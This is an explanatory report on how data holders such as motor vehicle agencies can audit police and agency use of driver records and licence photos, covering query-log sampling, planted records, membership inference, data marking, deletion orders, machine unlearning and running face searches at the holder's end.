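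Vague reasons are a bigger problem for auditors than silly ones. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism examined 200,000 searches from July to October 2025. In more than 1,800 of them, the only reason given was some version of "suspicious", according to Stop Flock's *Virginia Police Search Vehicle Surveillance Data 24/7. 'Why?' Isn't Always Clear*. Other officers used abbreviations such as "inv" or just "T". An auditor can't tell from any of these entries whether the officer was working on a real case or tracking a girlfriend.

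A joke entered as the reason for a search gives an auditor something to question. In Riverside, Illinois, a village trustee cited entries such as "LMAO" to argue that the police had not carried out the regular audits their own policy required. The public safety director replied that the department had corrected problems immediately, though he acknowledged that residents had pointed out some of them. The trustees voted in October 2026 not to renew the Flock contract. If users had picked their reasons from a menu, the log would have looked tidier, but it would not have contained the entries the trustee cited.

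Sometimes the reason for a search is clear and the dispute is about whether it should be allowed. EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, made more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the school district, over half of all their searches between January 2025 and March 2026. The district defended the searches as a way to prevent residency fraud. An auditor can count such searches accurately, but somebody else has to decide whether checking where pupils live is a proper use of police cameras.

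### Minnesota's audit of driver lookups

Minnesota had tried a statewide audit of driver record searches more than a decade earlier. In *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013), the state's Office of the Legislative Auditor estimated that more than half of the law enforcement users of its driver's licence database may have made questionable searches in a single year. Working without an AI model, the auditors looked for suspicious patterns, such as users who searched for people with their own surname or searched repeatedly for the same person.

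"May have" is important because an officer named Olson could have a good reason to stop someone else named Olson. The estimate also counts users, not searches. If half the users each made one improper search among a thousand proper ones, only about one search in 2,000 would be improper. Misuse can therefore be common among officers but very hard to find by checking searches at random.

The surname test depends on knowing who made each search. Minnesota's database had individual accounts, but the legible part of Washington's Nlets entry identifies only an agency. To run the same test on federal queries, Washington would need ICE or CBP to name the people who searched under each ORI.

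### How many random checks it takes

Suppose an auditor picks queries at random and always recognises an improper one. If a share *p* of all queries is improper, the chance that a single check finds nothing wrong is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one improper query is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, the auditor needs

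*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When misuse is rare, this is roughly 3 divided by *p*. If each check takes 15 minutes, the workload is as follows:

| Share of queries that are improper | Random checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 749 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7,489 |

One auditor could do the work in about two weeks if 1% of queries were improper, but would need nearly four years if 1 in 10,000 were. At the lower rate, Washington's eleven-month total would still include about 267 improper queries, and the auditor might find just one of them in that time.

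An audit that finds nothing wrong can also miss many improper queries. If an auditor checks 299 random queries and finds no misuse, the misuse rate is probably below 1%. But in Washington, a rate just under 1% would mean more than 26,000 improper queries.

Atlanta provides a real rate to compare with these examples, although it measures suspected rather than proven misuse. In September 2026 the city announced that its police had audited 115,578 Flock searches and flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07%, for further review. If all 79 were improper, a random sample would need about 4,400 searches to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

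The Atlanta audit took about a month. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each search would have taken almost 29,000 hours, so the police must have reviewed most of them much faster. The police chief then expected investigating the 79 to take up to 60 days. The low percentage may mean that Atlanta's officers rarely misuse the system, or that a quick look at the log rarely reveals misuse.

Illinois needed to check only 12 agencies because it found a fault in how Flock controlled access, and such a fault can affect many agencies at once. By the same formula, 12 agencies picked at random have a 95% chance of including at least one with a problem if the problem affects about 22% of agencies or more, though it is unclear how Giannoulias's office chose its 12. The ACLU of Oregon reports that 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, so even a small sample would be very likely to include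 some of them. But one officer's search for an ex-wife is a single entry in the log, and a sample of 12 would almost certainly miss it.

### Why each check needs a case file

The arithmetic holds only if auditors recognise an improper query when they check one, and with a log alone they usually won't. If they recognise only half of the improper queries they check, they need 598 checks instead of 299 at a misuse rate of 1%. If every officer has selected "investigation" from a menu and the auditor has nothing else to go on, no number of checks will be enough.

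The recipient's case file could show whom the agency was investigating, when it opened the case and what the driver had to do with it. In the Texas abortion search, for example, the log gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff's office and Flock maintained that deputies were only checking on the woman's welfare after finding a large amount of blood. EFF later reported that the responding investigator's affidavit contradicted that account. An auditor with only the log and the sheriff's explanation might have closed the matter as a search for a missing person.

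A case number in the log would help the auditor find the case file, but it would not prove that the search belonged to that case. An officer could enter the number of an unrelated burglary, so the auditor would have to check whether the file mentions the car.

A DMV's audit often stops at the query log, because the DMV has no general right to inspect ICE's files on a query that came through Nlets. A recipient may also have legitimate reasons to withhold its files, such as protecting an informant, and it can cite an open investigation, as Fargo's police did when Angela Lipps's lawyers asked for documents. An inspector inside the recipient agency could see more but would be less independent.

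A language model could compare a case file with a log entry in much less than 15 minutes, which would make tens of thousands of checks affordable. A person would still need to review the suspicious ones. But the recipient would have to hand over the files first, and faster checks would not make ICE any more willing to do that.

### Choosing which queries to check

An auditor can save a lot of time by focusing on queries that look suspicious. Suppose a log of one million queries contains 100 improper ones, and a simple filter selects 10,000 queries, including 50 of the improper ones. One in 200 of the selected queries is then improper, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the whole log. Checking 598 of the selected queries at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one improper query. At 15 minutes per check, this takes about 150 hours, while sampling from the whole log would take about 7,500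 hours for the same chance.

Sorting the log by officer and plate works well for catching officers who keep searching for the same person. According to a list kept by the Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, police arrested a Florida deputy who had allegedly used Flock 300 times to search for a woman he wanted to date. Reporters had noticed unusual patterns in the audit data. In a log the size of Washington's, checking 299 random searches would have had only about a 3% chance of including any of his 300. Sorting would have put his searches near the top.

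Auditors can apply some useful filters without a case file. Miller's 2026 roundup cites a Washington Post investigation of a man who searched Flock more than 60 times in the five years after he left a Georgia sheriff's office, repeatedly looking for a plate bearing his wife's middle name. Comparing the accounts in the log with the current staff list would have caught him on his first search after leaving. The Post counted at least 11 instances in which officials had discovered unauthorised users.

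A filter can also lead investigators from one database to another. In Waukegan, Illinois, police noticed many searches for vehicles registered to the department's employees and people they knew. They then extended their investigation to the state's law enforcement database and the FBI's national one. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an officer with five counts of official misconduct.

These methods tend to find stalkers and former employees, because their searches are often repeated or obviously strange. They are less useful for finding an immigration agent who looks up each plate once, during working hours, with a valid code. An auditor could look for an ORI that runs many different plates in quick succession far from the border, but an ordinary traffic patrol might produce much the same pattern. Auditors should keep some random checks, both to find misuse that their filters miss and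 to estimate how common misuse is overall. A filtered sample can't provide that estimate, because the auditor chose its searches for looking suspicious.

For immigration searches, a list of arrests is probably the best filter. Washington could ask lawyers and families for the names and plates of people agents had detained, with their consent, and search the log for all of them at once. The Gresham search took one second for one man, so even several thousand names should not take long. The state would still miss everyone whose plate agents had checked before letting them drive on.

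## Finding out what was done with a copy

A data holder can check searches by sorting and sampling its query log only if the searches pass through its own system. Searches of a bulk copy run on the recipient's computers, so the holder's log does not record them.

Minnesota's Department of Public Safety sells subscriptions to large data companies, which resell the data. Each subscriber receives all the department's driver or vehicle records, then daily files of changes. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Department of Public Safety* (2025) found that one subscriber's contract lacked the yearly independent audit that state law requires. The bulk files leave out Social Security numbers and photos, so a subscriber could not build a face search from them alone.

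The holder does not keep the DPPA's five-year list of later recipients either. Maryland MVA's *MVA Privacy Protection Agreement*, for example, leaves that to the recipient, so an illegal sale would appear on the list only if the recipient that made the sale recorded it.

An auditor without a log can still look for traces of the records. Planted records can reveal that a copy has gone elsewhere, whether or not anyone uses AI. Membership inference and data marking apply only to trained models, and the studies described here tested them on public photos, text and code, not driver records.

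### Planted records

Planted records, such as Florida's control records, are invented entries whose reappearance shows that somebody has used or passed on the data. American political committees, which must publish the names of many contributors, have a similar method. The law forbids others to use those names for fundraising, and the FEC, the federal campaign finance agency, lets a committee "salt" each report with up to ten fictitious contributors. If one of them receives a fundraising letter, somebody has probably misused the list.

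A DMV could plant records like this:

1. It invents a different driver for each recipient, with a postal address or phone number that its own staff monitor.
2. It adds the driver to the recipient's copy but not to the live database, where police might come across the entry.
3. It watches for letters and calls, and buys reports from data brokers to see whether the driver appears in them.
4. If the driver turns up, it checks which recipient had that entry.

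The DMV doesn't need access to the recipient's systems. False alarms should be rare if the name and address are unique, but a hacker who stole the recipient's copy could produce the same result as a recipient who sold it.

Missed cases are much more likely. If a recipient passes on a random 1% of its records, ten planted entries give only about a 10% chance that at least one is among them. Reaching 95% would take about 300 entries, and detection would still depend on somebody visibly using one. A recipient of daily updates might also spot a planted entry because the driver never moves house or renews a licence.

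A DMV could plant a photo too, perhaps of a computer-generated face. If it later searched an operator's face recognition system for that face and got the planted photo back, it would know that the operator's collection included the copy. This would work with any accurate model, but the operator would have to allow the search and show the results. Officers who use ICE's app for local police see only an instruction or a reference code, so they could not run this test.

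An auditor could ask a language model about the invented driver. If the model gave the correct address, that would be strong evidence that it had trained on the record or that its software could look the record up. A wrong answer would prove little, because models do not memorise everything they train on.

### Membership inference on language models

*Membership inference* asks whether a model behaves as if somebody had trained it on a given record. Models tend to perform slightly better on examples from their training data. For a language model, the test works as follows:

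1. The auditor gives the model the text of a record and obtains the probability that the model assigned to each word.
2. A formula combines these probabilities into a score for how well the model predicted the text.
3. The auditor compares the score with those of similar records that were not in the training data, or with the score from an earlier version of the model.
4. If the score passes a threshold chosen in advance, the test is positive.

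The auditor therefore needs word probabilities, which many commercial services restrict or withhold.

Researchers often summarise such tests by their *AUC*, the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random outsider. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reported AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.59 for a group of older methods. With false alarms on 10% of outsiders, those methods caught about 10% to 18% of the training texts.

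Newer methods can do much better. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested for texts used in *fine-tuning*, which is extra training on a smaller set of data. It measured how much fine-tuning had improved a model's predictions of words that the model had found hard to predict. The test reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.91 on two small models fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. With false alarms held to about 0.1%, it caught at least five times as many training texts as the next-best method. The test suits cases where an operator has fine-tuned an open-weight model, because the auditor can download the original for comparison.

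A positive result still might not show that the data came from the DMV. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) found that standard tests confuse a record with close copies of it. A driver's name and address may also appear in property records and brokers' files, and a model trained on those could test positive for the licence record.

Another problem with testing drivers one at a time is false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a test of five million drivers would flag about 5,000 people even if the model had never seen any of their records. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to limit the share of wrong entries in such a list, and a separate test for a whole collection. A DMV would usually learn more from the collection test, because it cares more about whether anyone trained on its copy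 than about which drivers' records were used.

### Membership inference on face recognition

A face recognition model produces templates instead of words, so the auditor has to compare templates. For each person in the training data, training makes the templates from that person's photos more alike. If several photos of one driver produce unusually similar templates, the model may have trained on that driver.

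Öztürk and Marcel measured this effect in 180 models they trained themselves (*Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition*, 2026). Their test needs at least two photos of a person, which a DMV may have from licence renewals. It also needs the templates the model computes from those photos, but an ordinary search shows the user only a candidate list.

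The test's accuracy depended most on how many people were in the training data. In fully trained models, it separated members from outsiders almost perfectly when the data covered 1,000 people. With 100,000 people, the best single measure had an AUC between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the model, and combining four measures raised this to between 0.68 and 0.80. A state's licence photos cover millions of people, so it would probably be even harder to tell whether any one driver's photo was used.

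A DMV could compensate by averaging the scores of thousands of drivers in the copy and comparing the result with the average for thousands of people outside it. Averaging removes much of the random variation, but it does not correct for a badly chosen comparison group. Öztürk and Marcel found that a change of pose alone could shift the AUC by 0.26, more than the 0.21 they attributed to training. If a DMV compared its licence photos with snapshots from the internet, it might mistake a difference between cameras for evidence of training.

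The comparison group should therefore consist of licence photos too. Drivers first licensed after the transfer are an obvious choice, but many are young and most have only one photo on file. A DMV could prepare for the test by leaving a random sample of drivers out of each copy, if the recipient's purpose allows it.

Other tests need different kinds of access. According to Öztürk and Marcel, Face-Auditor, which uses only similarity scores, has reached 99% accuracy, and a test that examines a model's internal activity has reached 90%. Face-Auditor was tried on four models and the other test on three, so the results are a weak guide to how either would perform on commercial products.

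### Data marking

*Data marking* alters records slightly before release so that a model trained on them shows a statistical trace. It avoids the search for a fair comparison group, because the data holder creates one in advance. *RepoMark* (2025) did this for computer code:

1. The owner makes several versions of each file that differ only in details such as the names of variables.
2. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others secret.
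3. An auditor measures how well the model predicts each version, which again requires the model's probabilities.
4. The auditor ranks the versions of each file. If the published ones come out on top much more often than chance would allow, somebody probably trained the model on them.

The same approach might work on driver records that a supplier used to train a language model. Suppose a DMV made ten versions of each of 20 addresses, with small differences in punctuation and abbreviation, and released one version of each at random. In a model that had never seen them, about two of the 20 released versions should rank first among their ten. Ten or more would do so by luck only about once in 140,000 tests, a false alarm rate that the DMV could defend in court. But many companies standardise addresses before using them, which would erase the differences.

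For images, *SpectralCanary* (2026) adds faint patterns to the training pictures and looks for them in the pictures a model generates. The method caught 91.1% of images from models trained on marked data, with false alarms on 1% of the others. In its worst setting it caught 65.9%. When the researchers pooled 30 images from each model, they classified 94.8% of the models correctly. The auditor needs the generated images but not the model's parameters.

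Those figures are for image generators, and a face recognition model doesn't output pictures that could be checked for a pattern. It also shrinks each photo first, to 112 by 112 pixels in Öztürk and Marcel's experiments, which could remove a faint mark. In *Radioactive Data* (2020), Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues tested image classifiers, which are closer to face recognition models, and detected marks when only 1% of the training images carried them. A DMV would have to show that a similar mark survived in a face recognition model and left the photo good enough to identify the driver.

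### How much a test result proves

Suppose a DMV thinks there is a 10% chance that a company trained a model on the DMV's records. Out of 1,000 companies under the same suspicion, 100 would be guilty and 900 innocent. A test that flags 10% of guilty companies and 0.1% of innocent ones would flag, on average, 10 guilty companies and 0.9 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged company is guilty is then 10 ÷ 10.9, or about 92%.

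If the test instead caught 10% of true cases and raised false alarms in 10% of the others, it would flag ten guilty companies and 90 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged company was guilty would still be 10%, so the DMV would have learned nothing from the test.

In general, if *s* is the initial suspicion, *t* the share of true cases caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the suspicion after a positive result is

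*s* × *t* / (*s* × *t* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

The following table starts from a 10% suspicion each time:

| Test | True cases caught | False alarms | Suspicion after a positive | Suspicion after a negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict hypothetical test | 10% | 0.1% | 92% | 9% |
| Equal rates | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One of the better older tests on language models | 17.5% | 10% | 16% | 9% |
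| Face recognition, 100,000 people (estimate) | 13% | 1% | 59% | 9% |
| *SpectralCanary*, one image | 91.1% | 1% | 91% | 1% |

Öztürk and Marcel did not report how many members their test identified at a fixed false alarm rate, so the estimate is based on their best AUC, 0.80, and on the assumption that the scores of members and outsiders follow bell curves of equal width. The rows for real tests also use a result for one text, person or image as if it were a result for the company.

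The strict test and *SpectralCanary* give almost the same confidence after a positive result, because in both the share of true cases caught is roughly 100 times the false alarm rate. A negative result from the strict test is much less informative than one from *SpectralCanary*, because the strict test misses 90% of true cases. A company that passes it is therefore nearly as suspect as before. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) also cautions that a negative result does not prove an example was left out of training.

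A supplier can also weaken the evidence by *distillation*, which means training a second model to imitate the first and releasing only the second. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) found that this obscured the signal that tests of individual images rely on. It addressed this by comparing whole collections of images.

The DMV's initial suspicion matters as much as the test. If the DMV had started with a suspicion of 1%, a positive result from the strict test would raise that to about 50%. Testing every company that ever bought records would therefore produce many weak accusations, while testing one that a whistleblower had named could produce a strong accusation.

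### Use without training

None of these tests can show that somebody only ran a finished model on the copy. Running a model leaves its parameters, or weights, unchanged, so even the best test of the weights would find no trace.

Most of the misuse described so far would not require training a model on the copied data. An agency could take a copy of a state's licence photos, use a model that NEC or Clearview had trained on other faces to compute a template from each, and search them for people to deport. Membership inference and data marking would not detect this, because they test whether a model was trained on the photos. A planted face might reveal that the agency had the photos, but not whom it had searched for.

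Evidence of those searches would have to come from the operator's logs, stored templates, invoices or staff. Microsoft relied on business records of that kind when it investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud. A data holder can avoid depending on the operator for evidence only by keeping the data and having the model run where the data is held.

### Deletion certificates

Once misuse is discovered, the simplest remedy is for the recipient to delete the data and certify that it has done so. A case about dating photos shows how little an outsider can check. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company that OkCupid's founders had invested in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that OkCupid put no contractual limits on how Clarifai could use the photos.

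The FTC began investigating the transfer of OkCupid user photos to Clarifai after a New York Times article in 2019, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. No technical test had exposed the transfer. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not say how long it had used those models. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

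*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains why regulators depend on sworn certificates. A company can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. A certificate at least exposes whoever signs it to a charge of perjury if a copy turns up later.

### Orders to delete models

A rule that required a company to delete only the photos would let it keep what it gained from them. *Position* (2026) argues that such a rule rewards misuse, because the data's influence remains spread through the model's parameters. A company might decide that getting caught costs less than a licence.

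The FTC has sometimes gone further. In 2019 it ordered the deletion of algorithms derived from Facebook data that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected illegally. In January 2021 it applied the same remedy to face recognition in a settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Everalbum had 90 days to delete any models developed even partly from illegally collected user data. A year later the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had complied.

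The FTC's 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also covered misuse involving wrong outputs. The FTC had alleged that the chain's face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. According to *The Law of Stop*, the order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete the photos and videos it had collected for the system, along with any models derived from them, and had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

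By 2026 the FTC had become less willing to use this remedy. Its settlement with OkCupid in March prohibited the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices but did not require anyone to delete data or models, so Clarifai's deletions went further than the settlement required. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". He did not rule it out but said a remedy had to solve the problem.

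Meador's caution has some merit when the misused records are a small part of the training data, because deleting the whole model also destroys what the company built lawfully. But a settlement like OkCupid's does little to protect people whose photos have already reached another company.

The FTC's 2026 settlement with Kochava, a location data broker, requires Kochava's side to report to the FTC within 30 days of discovering that a recipient has shared precise location data in breach of its contract, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. A similar duty on resellers of driver records would help DMVs learn about onward transfers, but only those the reseller had noticed.

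The FTC has power over companies such as data brokers and model suppliers, but it could not order ICE to delete a model. A state would need a court order, or a promise of deletion in its own data-sharing agreement.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular records without destroying the whole model. The surest method is to retrain the model without them, which can take a great deal of computing. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This works well when a single driver asks for deletion, but it would save much less computing if the developer had to remove a DMV's entire copy, which might be spread across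 every part.

Approximate methods instead adjust a finished model until it performs as if it had never seen the data. They may hide information without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of them on language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. When the researchers stored the parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory, that figure rose to 83%.

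An auditor could use membership inference to check whether unlearning had worked, but only if the test could detect the records before unlearning. A test that misses 90% of true cases would pass most models even if no one had removed anything.

For face recognition, even perfect unlearning would do little to protect the drivers. These models can match people whose photos were never in their training data, so a model that had unlearned a driver's photos could still find her in a collection of licence photos. To prevent that, the operator would have to delete her photo and the template computed from it.

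## Running the model at the data holder's end

A data holder can also keep its records and run the model itself. For example, the police send a photo and a reason for the search, and the holder searches its own collection and sends back only the result. The holder then has direct evidence of each search, which it could never get if the search ran on a copy of its records on someone else's computers. The licence photo searches below all use an AI model, but OpenSAFELY, a health research platform that applies the same idea to patient records, mostly runs ordinary statistical code.

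### What the holder can record

When an officer fetches a driver's photo through Nlets, the DMV's log shows that the photo left. If the DMV runs a face search instead, it can log much more:

| What the holder can log | What the entry could settle later |
| --- | --- |
| The *probe image*, the photo of the unknown person | Which picture produced the lead |
| The requester, case number and stated reason | Whether the case file supports the search |
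| The model's version | Whether a fault found later affected this search |
| The threshold and the length of the candidate list | How easily a lookalike could have appeared |
| Every candidate and score | Whether the person arrested stood out from the others |
| The examiner's decision and the exact reply | Whether the requester received a warning |

With these entries, an expert working for the accused could repeat the search, provided the holder had kept the old model and could work out which photos were in the collection that day. The log would still not record what the police did with the answer. But the requester has to come back for every search, so the holder could refuse further searches until it received a report of the outcome. A holder that has handed over a bulk copy can't enforce reporting this way.

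### State searches for the FBI

The FBI has used this arrangement on a large scale. An agent sends a probe image to a unit called FACE Services, which searches the FBI's own database, mainly of criminal photos. The unit can also search other bodies' collections or ask those bodies to run the search. *Face Recognition Technology* (Goodwin, 2019), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, reports that 21 states took part by May 2019. From August 2011 to April 2019, the unit received 153,636 probe images and ran or requested 390,186 searches, about 2.5 per image. Its specialists review the photos that come back and give the agent at most two.

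EFF's *Database Guide*, which covers the years to 2020, shows that states divided the work differently. Many motor vehicle agencies searched their own photos on request. Maryland gave the FBI direct access to its database. Michigan's state police operated the system for licence photos that another department had collected, and ran the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest. Nevada's DMV took requests from outside agencies through a fusion center and counted 788 in just under three years. Idaho had agreed to run searches for the FBI but had no face recognition software. New York's DMV refused to let any police force or government agency search its photos by face.

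Colorado ran searches only for listed crimes, most of them serious, and returned only the "most probable" matches. But its request form told police to leave the request and any results out of their investigative reports, so a defendant might never learn of a search and would not know to ask the DMV for its log.

### What the auditors found

In 2016 GAO found that the FBI had not audited its unit's searches of outside databases. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), from the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, reported more than 36,000 unaudited searches of state licence and ID photos. Neither finding proved misuse. The FBI had also kept records of face searches in its own database since 2011, but had not used them to check whether state and local police were following its rules.

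After GAO's criticism, the FBI examined eight users of its own database and reported no significant breaches. It then audited FACE Services and concluded in April 2019 that the unit was obeying privacy law. Goodwin said that audit focused on the rules for the FBI's own photo system, so it gives less assurance about searches of licence photos. The audit was also not independent, because the FBI was reviewing its own unit.

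GAO met more resistance when it asked the FBI to find out whether each partner's system was accurate enough for criminal investigations. The Justice Department refused, arguing that the FBI had no authority over other agencies' technology, that its specialists reviewed the results, and that searching every available database was worthwhile regardless of accuracy. GAO accepted that the FBI could not set standards for the states, but replied that the FBI should assess the quality of the data it relied on. A state might have bought its system to catch licence fraud, which has different requirements. Fraud checks compare posed, well-lit portraits, while police often have a blurred still from a security camera.

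The FBI eventually surveyed its partners. Thirteen of the 21 state agencies answered, and none raised concerns, according to GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), a web page with later updates. GAO then closed the recommendation. A survey is weak evidence of accuracy, because an agency that has never tested its system on poor photos may have no concerns to report. GAO had closed all six of its recommendations by 2020, so its work is of little use for judging the systems that states run now.

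More recent changes have widened access to licence photos. McConvey (2026) reported in *NSW opens driver photo database to Commonwealth face matching* that organised crime reforms in New South Wales allow the state to take part in Australia's federal matching scheme. A 2023 federal law restricts most of that scheme to one-to-one checks, in which the requester names a person and learns whether a photo matches. These checks don't expose other people who look similar, but they can't be used to identify an unknown person.

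### Florida's shared system

In Florida, a sheriff's office runs the central system, rather than the body that collected the licence photos. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office launched the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES) in 2001 with the help of a $3.5 million federal grant. By 2022 it held more than 38.5 million images, including mugshots and licence photos. Officers elsewhere upload probe images and judge the results themselves. The sheriff's office can therefore log every search, but its staff do not have to review a match before an officer sees it.

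The Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law found in 2016 that 243 agencies were running close to 8,000 searches a month on Sheriff Bob Gualtieri's face recognition system. Users did not need reasonable suspicion to run a search, and the manual encouraged biometric identification "whenever practical". When asked whether his office audited searches for misuse, Gualtieri replied, "No, not really." The FBI had not signed an agreement for FACE Services to search the system, but the bureau's Florida field offices could search it. The local public defender's office reported that the sheriff had never disclosed a face search when turning over evidence that might help a defendant.

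Supporters can point to solved cases. According to Florida Trend's *Florida law enforcement's new tools of the trade*, the authorities credited the system with 1,000 successes up to 2013 and another 400 since then. The magazine reported about 4,600 queries a month, so the 1,400 successes roughly equal the number of queries run in nine days. Agencies may not report every success, and the count excludes wrong leads.

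Moving the search to the licensing department might not require a new supplier. The biometrics company IDEMIA (2025) lists both the Pinellas matching software and Florida's licence production among its work in the state.

### Robert Dillon's "93% match"

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A police officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently ran one of the poor-quality pictures through a face search. The sergeant told the investigator the picture was a "93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crabber who lived more than 300 miles away. The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from a line-up built around the match, much as a witness had picked Williams. A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges that October.

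The 93% figure measured the similarity of two face templates, not the probability that they showed the same man. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the sergeant did not say how many candidates the search had returned, how the others had scored, or that the picture was poor. If the next candidate had scored 92%, the investigator would have had good reason to treat the lead differently. These are allegations in a pending case. A data holder could prevent the problem by including the missing details in every reply.

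More than two and a half years after the search, the public court papers still leave open whose software matched Dillon. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed on 10 June, identified the system as FACES and sued Gualtieri as its operator. It also alleged that his office still conducted no internal audits. The amended complaint, filed on 13 July, dropped Gualtieri and no longer attributes the match to FACES. A reply giving the system's name and version would have settled the question at the time.

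While it was still a defendant, the Pinellas sheriff's office denied that it had failed to train officers. In a statement quoted in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), it said that face recognition results "are never matches". The office argued that only the officer who decided there was probable cause was liable. The Justice Department had similarly told GAO that the FBI's system could not produce false positives because it only produced leads. GAO disagreed, because nobody can judge a system's accuracy without knowing how often it returns the wrong person.

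The sheriff's office is right that a search result alone does not justify an arrest. But whoever runs the search decides what the officer sees. A central operator could reject a photo of a computer screen, or withhold the percentage. It could also go too far and withhold nearly everything, as with the ICE app for local police that NPR described.

### OpenSAFELY and English patient records

English health researchers have developed a stricter way of bringing the question to the data. OpenSAFELY lets them analyse the records of family doctors (GPs) without seeing any patient's file. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford builds the software, and the records stay in the data centres of TPP and Optum, the companies that already store them for GPs. Earlier plans to copy GP records into a central database had led three million people to opt out of research. Bennett Institute (2025) and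 OpenSAFELY describe the process:

1. The researchers propose a project, and NHS England, the body that runs the health service, decides whether to approve it.
2. They write their code using dummy data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones.
3. They submit the code through GitHub, a website for sharing software. The platform runs it on the real records, and a public dashboard shows who requested each run, what it did and when.
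4. The researchers view the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer called Airlock.
5. To take a result out, they explain what each file shows and how they have protected patients' privacy. Two trained people check the files separately, and nothing leaves until both approve.

The platform does not rely on removing names, because someone could still find a celebrity's record from facts already in the news. Researchers can keep their code private while they develop an analysis, but must publish it within 12 months of first running it on real records. The public can see at once that a run took place, but may wait up to a year to see exactly what it did.

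The restrictions have not stopped people from using the platform, which supported 181 projects from 30 organisations by February 2025, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025). But it depends on the companies that store the records. In January 2026 research access to Optum's data was closed until the company and NHS England could agree on funding.

Checking would be harder if the approved code trained an AI model and the researchers wanted to take the model away. A checker can see whether a table describes only two patients, but cannot tell by reading a model's parameters whether it has memorised someone's diagnosis. NHS England could instead keep the trained model inside the data centre and release only statistics about how well it performed.

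### What police could borrow

A DMV could copy several of these rules. It could approve one version of its face search software, log every run automatically and have two people check each result. It could also use test photos of volunteers to choose a threshold before anyone searched real drivers' photos.

OpenSAFELY protects people mainly by releasing results only about groups, which would not work for a detective who wants one person's name. The checkers would have to decide whether the match was good enough to release, which is harder than deciding whether a table is anonymous.

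A live public log could also warn a suspect. The DMV could instead publish monthly totals by agency and type of crime, and keep the full log for courts and inspectors. To show that nobody had altered the log, it could publish a daily *hash*, a short code computed from the log's contents. Changing even one entry would change the hash, but outsiders could not work out from the hash whom the police had searched for.

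Some police questions concern groups. An agency planning road patrols might need the number of lorries registered in each county, and a DMV could answer in much the same way as OpenSAFELY, without releasing any owner's name.

### Proving which program ran

Sometimes the holder cannot run the model on its own computers, perhaps because the supplier will not hand over the model. *Hardware attestation* lets the holder check which program is running on somebody else's machine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips that support it. In a face search it could work like this:

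1. The processor loads the search program into a part of memory that it encrypts, so that the machine's owner cannot read the contents.
2. It computes a hash of the program.
3. It signs the hash with a secret key that is unique to the chip and that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The DMV checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. If they agree, it sends the key that unlocks the licence photos.

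The approved hash has to cover the model's parameters and settings as well as the code. Otherwise the operator could lower the threshold and still pass the check. The program also has to be written so that it cannot save the photos elsewhere, since attestation confirms only which program is running, not whether it is well designed.

Attestation is only as reliable as the chip that produces the report. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted signing keys that would let someone forge the chip's report. The attack requires physical access to the server, so attestation protects better against remote hackers than against a dishonest operator who houses the server.

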